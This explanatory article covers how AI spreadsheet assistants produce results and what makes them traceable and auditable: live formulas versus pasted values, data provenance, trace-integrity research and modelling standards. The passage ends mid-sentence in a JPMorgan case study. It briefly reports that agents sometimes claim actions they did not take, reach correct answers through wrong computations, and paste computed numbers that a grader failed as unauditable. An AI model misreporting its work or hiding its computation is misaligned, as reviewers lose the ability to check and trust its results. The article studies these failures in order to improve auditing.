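# Traceability and Auditability of AI-Generated Data Analysis

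## How AI assistants analyse a spreadsheet

A data analysis is traceable if a reader can follow a result back to the data and operations that produced it. It is auditable if a competent outsider can check the result from the records kept, without asking whoever made it. Accountants and statisticians have long worried about both. Companies now sell AI assistants, products built on a language model that carry out an analysis when a user describes it in ordinary words, and these raise the same concerns. The user gets an answer in a minute or two, but someone still has to decide whether to rely on it.

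Some assistants work inside the user's spreadsheet and leave formulas there. Others run code on a different computer and return a number, a chart or a file. Where the computation runs, where the formulas or code are kept, and who can read them are separate questions. People treat these questions as one when they make the common claim that code run elsewhere is harder to check than formulas in the sheet, especially when the answer comes back as a fixed number.

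### Cells, formulas and references

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. Columns have letters and rows have numbers, so the cell in column C, row 5 has the address C5. A colon marks a block of cells, so A2:C7 means every cell from A2 across and down to C7. A workbook is the file that people save and email, and it holds one or more of these grids.

A cell can hold text, a number or a formula. A formula starts with an equals sign and calculates the cell's value, usually using references, which are the addresses of other cells. For example, `=C2+C3` adds the contents of C2 and C3. It is called a live formula because the program recalculates the sum if someone changes C2. If someone instead works out the sum on a calculator and types in the total, the cell holds a pasted value (often called "hardcoded"), which is a number without a formula. The two look the same on screen, so a reader has to select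 the cell and look at its contents to tell which it is.

A small table of sales will serve as the running example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Account type | Amount |
| 2 | Adams | paid | 400 |
| 3 | Adams | paid | 200 |
| 4 | Baker | trial | 500 |
| 5 | Chen | paid | 300 |
| 6 | Diaz | paid | 500 |
| 7 | Diaz | paid | 100 |

The question is how much revenue the business earns per paying customer. Baker has only a trial account, so Baker's 500 does not count. Adams and Diaz have two rows each, so the five paid rows belong to three customers. The paid amounts total 1,500, so revenue per paying customer is 1,500 / 3 = 500.

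### How a language model edits cells or runs code

A language model produces text. Given six rows of a spreadsheet, it could write an answer such as "500" directly, leaving no calculation for anyone to inspect. Makers of assistants therefore connect the model to tools. The software around the model, called the harness, adds to the model's input a description of each available operation, such as reading cells, writing to cells or running a program. The model outputs a request for an operation, the harness carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another request or a final reply. A product that repeats this loop many times without waiting for the user is usually called an agent.

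*Building Agent Mode in Excel* (2025), by a Microsoft employee who posts as tmobrien, explains how the company built Excel's editing agent. The software around the model sends it the user's request and a compact "blueprint" of the workbook, which describes its layout, values, charts and other objects, and maps which formulas depend on which cells. A whole workbook would overwhelm the model, so it requests further detail only where it needs it. The model also receives a condensed reference to Excel's thousands of functions, objects and programming commands. It then writes code that acts on the workbook through Excel's programming interface, reads back the result, and revises if the result falls short.

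As tmobrien noted, many spreadsheet errors are silent. A formula returns a plausible value, and the mistake surfaces much later, in somebody's conclusions. The agent therefore generates small tests of the expected outcome before it acts.

An assistant inside the workbook also writes code, but in this design the code puts formulas into cells and Excel does the arithmetic.

### The request inside the workbook

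Suppose the user has the sales table open and types into the assistant's side panel: "Work out revenue per paying customer and put it next to the data." The harness passes on the request with a description of the sheet. The model produces code that enters three formulas, Excel calculates them, and the harness returns the values so that the model can check them against the request. The sheet might then contain this:

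| Cell | Contents | Value on screen |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | `=SUMIFS(C2:C7,B2:B7,"paid")` | 1,500 |
| F3 | `=COUNTA(UNIQUE(FILTER(A2:A7,B2:B7="paid")))` | 3 |
| F4 | `=F2/F3` | 500 |

F2 adds the amounts in column C where column B is "paid". F3 counts the distinct customers on those rows, and F4 divides F2 by F3. Anyone who opens the workbook can trace F4 back to F2 and F3, and from those to the six rows of data. If Chen's payment turns out to be 600, not 300, the user corrects C5 and F4 changes to 600 without further help from the assistant.

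Anthropic's Claude add-in for Excel stores the side-panel chat history in the user's browser and does not sync it across devices. A colleague who receives the workbook by email gets the formulas, but not the conversation that led to them.

### The request in a separate environment

Now suppose the user uploads the same file to a chat assistant and asks the same question. The harness copies the file into a separate environment, a computer or isolated container away from the workbook, often called a sandbox. The model writes a short program, typically in the programming language Python:

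```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_excel("sales.xlsx")
paid = df[df["Account type"] == "paid"]
print(paid["Amount"].sum() / paid["Customer"].nunique())
```

The program loads pandas, a library for working with tables, and reads the file. It keeps the rows where the account type is "paid", adds up their amounts, and divides by the number of different customers. It prints 500.0. The harness passes that output to the model, which writes a reply such as "Revenue per paying customer is 500."

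The user's workbook has not changed. If the user types 500 into F4, the cell will contain the number but no formula, and the five lines of Python that calculated it will remain in the chat. The assistant could also have returned a chart as an image or created a new spreadsheet file for download.

Both routes depend on interpreting "paying customer" as a customer with "paid" in column B. A reader can find this interpretation in the formulas in F2 and F3 or in the fourth line of the program, but not in the number 500 alone.

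### Products that work in the open workbook

The main AI assistants for Excel in late 2026 are Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and Microsoft's Copilot in Excel. The first two are add-ins, programs from companies other than Microsoft that open in a panel beside the grid. A product's name is not enough to identify the model it uses. *Excel Updates & Release Notes*, Releasebot's collection of Microsoft's monthly notes, lists models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in Copilot's menu as of November 2026, so the same model can run inside quite different harnesses.

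According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026), calculations run in Excel itself, so teams can trace assumptions, audit formulas and verify how the results were produced. The company also promises that ChatGPT will link each answer to the relevant cells and ask permission before making any change. But in its help page, *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, OpenAI warns that outputs may be incomplete or wrong. It advises users to review formulas and changed cells before relying on them, and to duplicate the file before doing important work.

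Anthropic says that Claude for Excel gives answers with clickable citations to individual cells, preserves existing formula relationships when it edits, and warns users before overwriting data. The company also advises against using the product for "audit-critical calculations without verification". An older Anthropic help article, *Use Claude for Excel*, describes an optional "Claude Log" tab in which the assistant lists its actions turn by turn. Because the tab is part of the workbook, anyone who receives the file also receives the log, but not the chat history.

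Chris Menard Training's *Excel Copilot Now Works on Local Files (Edit with Copilot)* reports that Microsoft's editing agent, Edit with Copilot, was originally called Agent Mode. According to tmobrien, Microsoft promises that the agent is designed to carry out all computations on the grid and not hardcode values. Most of Microsoft's additions since then concern the edits themselves. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026) introduced a switch between chatting and editing, a mode that presents a plan before making changes, and highlighting of altered cells that disappears once the user is done. Two months later, Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026) announced that Excel's list of changes would attribute Copilot's edits to Copilot and show them alongside those of human colleagues.

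An edit history of that sort can establish that Copilot changed F4, and when, but not whether the formula now in F4 is right. Microsoft's support page is cautious on that point and recommends against using Copilot for decisions in sensitive areas "such as finance, legal, or medical topics". This is awkward because the June announcement addresses finance professionals from its first paragraph.

### Products that run code elsewhere

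The same three companies also sell assistants that analyse data by running code. ChatGPT's data analysis feature runs Python in a Jupyter notebook, which executes code in steps and keeps the results of earlier steps available to later ones. In *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, OpenAI asks users to review "the generated code, outputs, and assumptions" before relying on a result, and to ask for a particular method if the answer depends on one. Microsoft recommends its Analyst agent for Python-based analysis across several files. Claude's ordinary chat runs code in an isolated container. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, users get readable summaries of what the assistant does there and can review and audit the actions themselves.

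Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began as software development tools, and they can analyse data because they write and run programs. The programmer Simon Willison called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, because it can do any computer task that can be achieved with code or terminal commands. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than a million of Codex's roughly five million weekly users were using it for work outside software. In the same announcement, OpenAI merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses Codex technology to produce spreadsheets, slides and documents.

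Claude Cowork is Anthropic's counterpart to Claude Code for office work and uses the same architecture. It started in January 2026 as a program on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, it now runs code on Anthropic's servers and reaches local files through the desktop app. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that since September the company has been extending Cowork's abilities to every conversation with Claude, so users no longer have to pick a mode to start a long analysis. In *Claude Cowork*, Anthropic promises users that they will see each step, with the files opened, the tools used and the choices made. But that promise is to the person who gave the task. Anthropic does not yet let users share Cowork sessions, only individual items created in them, so a reviewer may have only the finished file.

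The two groups of products have begun to overlap. Codex can work on an open Excel workbook through the ChatGPT add-in, and can use code and local files in the same task. OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work* cautions that Codex may not use this direct control for every spreadsheet request. A user therefore can't tell from the name "Codex" alone how a given figure was produced. Copilot can now run Python from within the workbook.

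### Where the code runs and what comes back

Code running in a separate environment can return a workbook with live formulas by writing, for example, the text `=F2/F3` into F4 instead of the calculated result. Anthropic instructs Claude to do this in its guidance for spreadsheet tasks, reproduced on a third-party site as Anthropic's *xlsx*: "Always use Excel formulas instead of calculating values in Python and hardcoding them." Under this guidance, LibreOffice, a free spreadsheet program, then recalculates the file. Python assembles the workbook and LibreOffice does the arithmetic, both outside the user's copy of Excel.

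The reverse can happen as well. Nothing in the nature of an add-in prevents it from entering a bare 500 in F4. Place of execution and form of delivery therefore vary independently:

| | F4 contains `=F2/F3` | F4 contains `500` |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant edits the open workbook | A reader can follow F4 back to the six rows | The workbook shows no calculation, although the work took place in Excel |
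| Code runs in a separate environment | The returned file carries the calculation with it | The calculation is in the code and the chat, if anyone has kept them |

Real files often mix these cases. An assistant might use Python to remove Baker's row, write the five remaining rows to a new sheet, and total them there with `=SUM(C2:C6)`. The total is a live formula and gives the correct value, 1,500. But a reader who traces it finds only five rows and can't tell that there was a sixth, because the step that removed Baker is only in the Python program.

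## What makes an analysis traceable, auditable or correct

The `=SUM(C2:C6)` total is correct and can be traced to the cells it adds, but a reader can't check whether the assistant was right to drop Baker's row. An analysis can easily have some of the properties "traceable", "auditable", "correct", "replayable" and "transparent" without the others, though people often use the first three words interchangeably.

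### Five properties

Traceability concerns a result's lineage, the chain of inputs and operations that leads to it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) cites a broad definition from the international standard for software life cycles, under which traceability is the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between, for example, a requirement and a task. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more demanding definition from legal and policy work, which requires that an investigator be able to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a particular time.

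Whether an outsider can audit a result depends on what the records contain. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a database and logs that the call happened, but not the query or the data returned. An auditor can't reconstruct the call from that entry. If a rule depends on the missing details, the auditor also can't determine whether the agent complied with it, however many other events the log contains.

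*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to whole claims. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the claim has to specify the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it (and who writes them), and the rule for deciding. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao's claims are about an agent's conduct, but a figure in a spreadsheet needs much the same treatment. "Revenue per paying customer is 500" does not specify a period or define a paying customer. An outsider can settle the claim once it includes "in this file, counting customers with 'paid' in column B".

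A trace is the record of the computation actually performed: the data, the operations, the code or query, and the output. A result is replayable if someone can rerun the recorded computation on the same data and get the same result. Five lines of pandas are easy to replay, but replay is harder if the language model does part of the analysis itself, for example by sorting customer complaints into categories, because a second run may sort them differently. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) lists causes of such differences, including randomness in how models generate text, variation in outside services and drift in the underlying infrastructure.

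A result is transparent if the people who rely on it can see how it came about, in a form they understand. A Python program can therefore be transparent to one colleague but not to another. A result is correct if it is the right answer to the question asked, given the data.

A bare "500" in an email is correct but has none of the other four properties. Suppose instead that F3 counts the five paid rows rather than the three paying customers, so F4 wrongly shows 1,500 / 5 = 300. Anyone can still see, follow, rerun and check the calculation if the formulas are visible and the file includes the data and a written definition of "paying customer".

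The remaining pairs come apart too:

| Has this property | Lacks this one | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | Auditable | F4 leads back to the six rows, but nobody wrote down what "paying customer" should mean, so an outsider has to ask |
| Replayable | Traceable | A program with no readable source code returns 500 every time, but its users can't find out which rows it counts |
| Transparent | Traceable | A note explains that the figure is paid revenue divided by paying customers, but does not identify the file |
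| Auditable | Replayable | A log lists every complaint with the category the model chose; an outsider can check each one, but a rerun gives other categories |
| Transparent | Auditable | The user watches every step on screen and nobody saves the steps |
| Replayable | Transparent | A colleague who can't read Python reruns the script and gets 500 again |

An outsider can also audit a result without tracing it. Given the six rows and a definition, a reviewer can work out 500 without looking at how the assistant got there. This takes a minute for six rows, but for a forecast built from forty files it could mean doing the whole job again. If the two results disagreed, the reviewer still wouldn't know which step caused the difference.

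### Where a value came from and why it is there

Database researchers have worked on lineage since the early 1990s, usually under the name "provenance". *Why and Where* (Buneman et al., 2001) distinguishes where-provenance, the locations in the source data from which a value came, from why-provenance, the source records that influenced the value's presence in the result.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) uses a travel website to illustrate the difference between where-provenance and why-provenance. A query for the phone numbers of agencies that offer boat tours returns, among other results, HarborCruz, 831-3000. The phone number's where-provenance is the cell it came from, in HarborCruz's row of the agencies table. The result also depends on a row in the tours table that lists a HarborCruz boat trip to Monterey, so its why-provenance is both rows. If the tours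 table is wrong and HarborCruz runs only trains, the phone number is still accurate but should not be in the result.

Strictly defined, where-provenance covers only copied values, so a sum or an average has none. No cell in the sales table contains the 1,500 in F2, for example. *You Say 'What', I Hear 'Where' and 'Why'* (Müller, Dietrich and Grust, 2018) uses a broader definition that suits calculations better. In that definition, where-provenance includes cells whose values a query copied or transformed, and why-provenance consists of the cells it checked to determine what belongs in the output. The where-provenance of the 1,500 is therefore the five paid amounts in column C, and its why-provenance is the word "paid" beside each amount.

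Totals have also been a problem in provenance theory. In *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) showed that an established method, which attaches provenance to whole rows, does not work for queries that add up or average values. Their solution was to attach provenance to the individual values as well.

Baker appears in neither list for F2, since Baker's row contributed nothing to the total. Yet the total would be 2,000 if someone changed "trial" to "paid" in B4. Cheney, Ahmed and Acar (2007), in *Provenance as Dependency Analysis*, define provenance in a way that captures this: an output depends on an input if changing the input may change the output. Their example is an average molecular weight that comes out negative, which is impossible. The cells it depends on include the weights that went into the average and also the identifiers that determined which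 weights to include. By this definition F2 depends on B4, but not on Baker's 500 in C4, which has no effect while B4 contains "trial". (They also proved that no program can always find the smallest correct set of dependencies, so practical methods may list some cells that don't matter.)

The choice of definition affects which mistakes a checker can find. With a list of the records that contributed to a total, a checker can find a record that should not be there, but not one that was wrongly left out. To find a missing record, the checker needs the filter itself or a list of everything the total depends on.

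An auditor can also start from a source record instead of a result. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026), a framework for auditing data that organisations share, uses why-provenance for backward queries, which trace a result to its sources, and forward queries, which trace a record to everything it contributed to. F4 should not appear in the results of a forward query on Baker's row.

### A right answer from a wrong computation

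Suppose the assistant forgets to exclude the trial account. It adds up all six rows to get 2,000, counts four customers, and reports that revenue per paying customer is 2,000 / 4 = 500. This is the correct figure, so a reviewer who knows the answer should be 500 will approve it.

Then someone discovers that Diaz's payment in C6 should have been 800, not 500. The paid amounts now total 1,800, so the correct answer is 1,800 / 3 = 600. The faulty computation gives 2,300 / 4 = 575.

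The first answer was right only because Baker's 500 happened to equal the average for the paying customers. If *n* customers spend *m* each on average, wrongly including one more who spent *b* moves the average by (*b* − *m*) / (*n* + 1). When *b* and *m* are both 500, the error is zero. Once the true average rises to 600, the error is −100 / 4 = −25, and the resulting 575 is plausible enough to escape notice. Lineage would have exposed the mistake before the correction, because the total used six rows and only five belong to paying customers.

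### Trace integrity

In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tried to measure how often such errors occur. In their example, an analyst leaves out trial accounts and asks in which region the average active customer brought in the most revenue during the previous quarter. An assistant might name the right region even though it computed total revenue, included trial accounts, or used the calendar quarter instead of the company's fiscal quarter. They attribute these errors to a "Structure Gap" between a request in ordinary language and the exact operations needed to satisfy it.

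They propose seven properties that a trace should have. The failures in this table are adapted to the sales example:

| Property | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The trace records the choices needed to answer the question | It contains 500, but not which accounts count as paying |
| Executable | It includes a query, program or plan that someone can run or check mechanically | It consists of a paragraph of explanation |
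| Schema-valid | The tables and columns it refers to exist | It filters on "Status", but the column is "Account type" |
| Operator-faithful | Its operations match the request | It adds up all six rows |
| Replayable | A rerun on the same data, in the same environment, gives the same result | The file has changed since, and nobody kept the old version |
| Answer-consistent | The reply follows from the computation | The program prints 500 and the reply gives 550 |
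| Auditable | A reviewer can inspect the computation, its assumptions and any failure | Only the final answer survives |

A trace can have all seven and still be based on bad data. Dutta and Moharir state that trace integrity does not guarantee that the data is complete or suitable for the decision.

To make the properties checkable, they want the assistant to produce an "execution contract", a short structured record of the computation it intends to carry out. For the sales question, a simplified contract might look like this:

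```
task:          revenue per paying customer
table:         sales
filter:        Account type = "paid"
numerator:     SUM(Amount)
denominator:   COUNT(DISTINCT Customer)
plan:          filter, sum, count, divide
verification:  pending
```

A checking program can confirm that the columns exist and then compare the contract with the code. If the code has no filter on account type, the check fails, even though the answer is 500. By default, the assistant should write the contract before it sees the values in the data, because a model that already has a result can fit a plausible plan to it. Dutta and Moharir call this the Isolation Principle. They allow exceptions for jobs such as finding outliers, where the assistant has to look at the values first, but it should record the reason in the contract.

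Their measure of accidental success is the Correct Answer / Invalid Trace rate, or CAIT rate:

CAIT rate = (correct answers whose trace fails the check) / (all correct answers)

The test ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark that pairs questions about databases with reference SQL queries. In the "Direct SQL" condition, the model wrote a query straight away. In "Operation Summary + SQL", it first described the intended operations in words, and in "Contract-First SQL", it first wrote a contract. An answer counted as correct if the query returned the same rows as the reference query. To check the trace, a program broke the reference query into parts such as tables, joins, filters and groupings, and failed any trace with a critical mismatch, such as a missing filter or the wrong kind of average. It also failed queries that did not run or that contradicted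 their own contract.

| | Direct SQL | Operation Summary + SQL | Contract-First SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| Queries that ran | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Traces that passed | 39% | 43% | 40% |
| Answer consistent with trace | 84% | 67% | 82% |
| CAIT rate | 55.0% (11 of 20) | 59.1% (13 of 22) | 45.8% (11 of 24) |
| 95% confidence interval for the CAIT rate | 31.5–76.9% | 36.4–79.3% | 25.6–67.2% |

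About half of the correct answers had a trace that failed. Each condition had only 20 to 24 correct answers, so the confidence intervals are very wide and overlap almost entirely. The test therefore provides no evidence that writing a contract first lowers this rate. Dutta and Moharir don't claim that it does, and they didn't test the Isolation Principle, because they didn't vary when the model could see the data.

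The rate also doesn't measure how often correct answers come from wrong computations, because the checker compares structure and can reject a query that is equivalent to the reference but written differently. For example, revenue per paying customer can be computed as total revenue divided by the number of paying customers, or as the average of the three customers' totals (600, 300 and 600). The two always agree, but a checker written to match the first form might reject the second. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their figure mixes real mismatches with cases that the checker could not verify.

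The reference queries may also contain errors. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8 percent of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev. One question is about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports a separate manual check of the larger BIRD development set that corrected 412 examples. Some answers marked correct in the trace test may therefore be wrong, and some traces marked invalid may be better than the reference.

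According to the published counts, 249 queries ran across the three conditions. Of the 122 whose traces passed, 31 (25 percent) gave the correct answer, compared with 35 of the 127 whose traces failed (28 percent). Queries that passed the check were therefore no more likely to give the correct answer. Ambiguous questions, faulty references and the checker's strictness may explain part of this. The test establishes that agreement with a reference answer and agreement with a reference computation are different measurements, but not that this checker can identify sound computations. It also used only one small model, which got fewer than a quarter of the questions right, so it provides little evidence about how often stronger assistants reach correct answers by accident.

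### The argument against fixed results from elsewhere

If a right answer can hide a wrong computation, then whoever relies on the answer has a reason to want the computation as well. This is the background to the common complaint about assistants that run code in a separate environment and return fixed numbers. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A pasted value carries no link to its inputs.
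2. The computation behind it is not available where the person checking can reach it.
3. The assistant's own account of what it did cannot replace that record.
4. The people who must check the work read cells more easily than code.

Therefore, such results are harder to check than work done in the workbook.

Premise 1 is true by definition. But it concerns how results are delivered, so it counts against separate environments only to the extent that assistants there return fixed numbers.

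Premise 2 depends on the product and on what its users save. *Data Analysis in the Era of Generative AI* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described an early version of the problem, comparing ChatGPT, running code, with more interactive tools on a charting task. ChatGPT showed the user its code, but users had no easy way to track successive versions, and going back to an earlier one could make the model redo a step, possibly with a different outcome.

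A record can also exist but be useless to the person checking. Azarang examined 15 public software projects selected because they use tools that certify how a release was built. Seven published releases containing only source code, so outsiders could not verify the promised certification for those releases. Outsiders may likewise be unable to check the code behind a pasted 500 if it is in a chat that only the requester can open.

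The argument for premise 3 does not assume that the assistant is dishonest, although agents do sometimes report things they did not do. An explanation is more text from the model, and it can be clear and sound sincere yet differ from the code. In Dutta and Moharir's test, consistency was lowest, at 67 percent, when the model described its operations in words first. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a complete account of what influenced an answer would not establish what supports it, since a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Zhao stresses that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. By that standard, a log of executed code saved by the harness is better evidence than the model's summary. Auditors also treat what people tell them as weaker evidence than what they can inspect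 or recompute.

Whether premise 4 is true depends on the people involved, and it is not obviously true even in the small example. The formula in F3, `=COUNTA(UNIQUE(FILTER(A2:A7,B2:B7="paid")))`, does the same job as `paid["Customer"].nunique()` in the Python program, and someone who has never seen either may find the Python easier. The formula's advantage may come from the spreadsheet around it, where the reader can click on the formula and see the rows it refers to.

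Which premises matter depends on whether the reviewer has the code. If the code is gone, premise 4 is irrelevant because it makes no difference whether the reviewer could have read it. If the code comes attached to the workbook, premise 2 is false and the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4. The conclusion is a comparison, so it also requires that assistants working in the workbook leave live formulas there and that reviewers can find mistakes in them, which none of the premises establishes.

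## What is lost when a result is pasted as a fixed value

A result of 500 pasted as a fixed value has no link to the sales table it came from. With a link, the spreadsheet program could update the result when the table changes, and readers could trace the number back to its source.

### The dependency graph

When someone enters a formula, Excel reads the references in it and stores which cells the formula uses. These links form a dependency graph, a network with an arrow from each cell to every formula that refers to it. A formula's precedents are the cells it uses, and a cell's dependents are the formulas that use it. For the three formulas that calculate revenue per paying customer, the graph contains these links:

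| Cell | Direct precedents | Direct dependents |
|---|---|---|
| F2 (paid revenue) | B2:B7, C2:C7 | F4 |
| F3 (paying customers) | A2:A7, B2:B7 | F4 |
| F4 (revenue per paying customer) | F2, F3 | none |

Suppose someone corrects Diaz's payment in C6. Excel follows the arrow from C6 to F2 and marks F2 as out of date, then does the same for F4. It recalculates F2 before F4 because F4 uses the new total. It doesn't recalculate F3, which doesn't use column C. This procedure works only if the formulas can be ordered so that each one comes after its precedents. If F2 also referred to F4, no such order would exist, and Excel would warn the user about a circular reference.

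A reviewer can follow the same arrows in Excel. The Trace Precedents command draws them from F2 and F3 to F4, and a second click extends them back to the sales table. Trace Dependents starts from a source cell and draws arrows to the results that use it.

A formula's precedents include cells that don't currently affect its value. Baker's 500 in C4, for example, is in the range C2:C7, but a condition in the formula excludes it. This helps a reviewer looking for records that someone wrongly left out, who can see both the row and the condition that excludes it. However, Trace Precedents arrows don't lead to a cell whose address the formula builds from text with Excel's INDIRECT function.

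### One correction, two results

A user could also put the whole calculation in a single cell:

`=SUMIFS(C2:C7,B2:B7,"paid")/COUNTA(UNIQUE(FILTER(A2:A7,B2:B7="paid")))`

Suppose F4 contains this formula and G4 contains a pasted 500. When the user corrects Diaz's payment in C6 from 500 to 800, F4 changes to 600, but G4 still shows 500. Excel doesn't warn that G4 is out of date, because G4 has no precedents. Tracing the dependents of C6 produces an arrow only to F4, so the user can't tell from the workbook that G4 relied on the old amount.

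The stale number can also affect live formulas. If G5 contains `=G4*40`, a forecast for forty paying customers, it shows 20,000 instead of 24,000. A reviewer can trace G5 back only as far as G4.

Errors are harder to locate, too. Suppose the assistant had returned 300 for the original data. A reviewer who had the formula could see that it was missing `UNIQUE` and therefore counted five rows instead of three customers. With only a pasted value, the reviewer couldn't tell whether 300 came from that mistake, from taking the median of the five paid amounts, or from returning the amount Chen paid. Each of these would need a different correction.

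A number can match the expected answer even when the calculation behind it is wrong. In *MBABench* (2026), Yen, Poeltl and colleagues tested AI assistants on building complete financial workbooks. In one task, an assistant had to add up the previous four quarters but used a window that was off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so similar that the answer still matched the expected one. A language model that graded the whole workbook found the mistake, which a comparison of final values would have missed. In another task, an assistant filled the output columns of a trading simulation with correct numbers it had computed elsewhere, and the grader failed the workbook as "unauditable".

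A pasted value also prevents the user from trying another assumption. Someone who wants to know what happens if trial customers count can edit the condition in F4, but with G4 they can only ask for a new number. This matters a great deal in finance, where, according to Yen and colleagues, an analyst hands over a model and managers then dispute its assumptions, such as whether a product will grow by 2 or 5 percent a year. Managers often experiment with the workbook themselves, on a tight schedule, so a correct answer to the analyst's original question is of limited use to them.

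Finally, a reader can't tell a computed number from one that somebody typed. The 500 in G4 might be the output of a Python program, a figure from an email, or a placeholder that nobody replaced. Kwak (2013) complained in *The Importance of Excel* that spreadsheets have no audit trail, so people can type over a number without knowing it. Excel's newer edit histories reduce that problem, but they don't show how Copilot arrived at a number it entered.

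One pasted value can make a whole column slower to check. Under the UK Department for Education's modelling standard, *Workbook, worksheets and formula design*, a reviewer should be able to read the top formula in a column and assume that it continues to the bottom. If a column of 1,000 formulas may contain a few pasted numbers, the reviewer has to look for them.

### Why modelling codes separate inputs from calculations

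Professional spreadsheet builders had rules about fixed numbers long before AI assistants. The *Financial Modelling Code* (2024), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), is a widely applicable set. The institute compared seven existing methodologies and consulted more than a dozen organisations, so the code is good evidence of what practitioners agree on. It offers no experimental evidence that spreadsheets built this way contain fewer errors.

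The code recommends separate areas for inputs, calculations and outputs. Each input should have one location, and every calculation that uses it should refer to that location. If a tax rate appears in a single labelled cell, a user can find it, question it and change it once. If someone has typed the rate into thirty formulas, the user may miss one when changing it. When inputs have their own area, a reviewer also knows that a bare number in the calculation area needs an explanation.

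ICAEW's code uses "hardcoding" more narrowly than most discussions of AI assistants do, to mean a fixed value inside a formula, such as the 3 in `=SUMIFS(C2:C7,B2:B7,"paid")/3`. The sum updates with the data, so the formula correctly shows 600 after the correction to Diaz's payment. But if Baker then becomes a paying customer, revenue rises to 2,300 and the formula still divides it by 3, giving about 767 instead of 2,300 / 4 = 575. A user has little reason to suspect the cell, because it contains a formula and updated correctly after the previous change. ICAEW's *Intro to financial modelling part 15* warns that such values are hard to spot and can produce wrong outputs if someone overlooks them during an update.

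The institute does not want people to turn every number into an input. It accepts 24 in a formula that converts days to hours, but not in one that adds 24 staff, because the number of staff could change. It also recommends labelling constants that readers may not recognise, such as 3.28084, the number of feet in a metre.

Live formulas can also fail these standards. ICAEW advises splitting complex calculations into stages, which favours the separate F2, F3 and F4 over the single long formula. It discourages array formulas, which operate on whole blocks of values, as `FILTER` and `UNIQUE` do. It also warns against leaving a workbook in manual calculation mode. In that mode, Excel recalculates only when the user requests it, so F4 could still show 500 after the correction even though its formula is sound.

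The code also calls VBA, the programming language built into Excel, a "weapon of last resort" for model design, because users who can't follow a VBA program can't verify or change it. So even when a calculation is in the same file as its result, many users may be unable to check it.

### When a fixed value is legitimate

Every chain of references has to end in fixed values. The six amounts in column C are fixed, which is fine because they are the data. An assumption such as a growth rate of 3 percent can also be fixed, provided that it has a label and sits with the other inputs. Readers need to know where an input came from, and a formula could not show them that.

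Some numbers should stay fixed when the data changes. If a company values its foreign sales at the 31 December exchange rate, a cell that fetched the latest rate would be wrong by January. If the board received a figure of 500 in March, the archive should still show 500 after someone corrects Diaz's payment. It is best to keep both numbers, with the fixed one labelled "As reported, 31 March" and a live formula next to it. Readers can then see that the correction changed the figure by 100.

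ICAEW describes a case where the pasted number is a calculated result. A financial model may contain a circular reference, such as when a company's interest depends on its debt and its debt depends on the interest. One solution is a macro, a small program that copies the calculated interest, pastes it back as a fixed value and repeats this until the number stops changing. ICAEW's code permits this if the workbook carries a clear warning that the values "may not be live", for example through a check. The check could subtract the pasted interest from the newly calculated interest and raise an alert when the difference isn't zero.

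An assistant that pastes a result could similarly write the date, the source file, the definition of "paying customer" and the location of the code next to G4. G4 still would not update, but readers would know that the number is a snapshot and where to find the calculation. The note should go in the workbook itself, since ICAEW advises against keeping documentation in a separate file or email that may become separated from the model, a risk that also applies to most chat transcripts.

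### JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheets

A trading loss at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 involved both hand-copied data and a faulty calculation. The bank's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. The following January, JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) announced the release of an internal task force's findings. Two months later, the U.S. Senate's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a subcommittee staff report, quoted those findings at length and added interviews and emails.

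Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a given period. JPMorgan used one-day VaR to limit how much risk its traders could take. In January 2012, one of the bank's offices exceeded its limit for four days. The bank then approved a new VaR model, which on its first day gave $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old model. The bank did not lower the limit to match, so the traders could take on more risk. By the end of March, the portfolio had roughly tripled.

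The new model ran on Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data between them. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who designed the model, told the Senate investigators that this often took hours each trading day, and that the bank never gave him enough money for a database to automate it. The bank's model reviewers had called the process "error prone" but approved the model on condition that the office automate it. According to the task force, the office never did, and nobody followed up.

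Each manual paste broke the dependency graph between workbooks. A later correction to the source data would not reach the copy, and a reviewer who traced a result would arrive at a number with no precedent cells. ICAEW also advises against links between workbooks, so they are not an easy remedy. Hagan wanted an automatic feed from a database.

But the error that the task force considered most significant was in the calculation. The model needed the relative change in certain rates from one day to the next. In the task force's words, quoted by Kwak, "the spreadsheet divided by their sum instead of their average". The two versions are:

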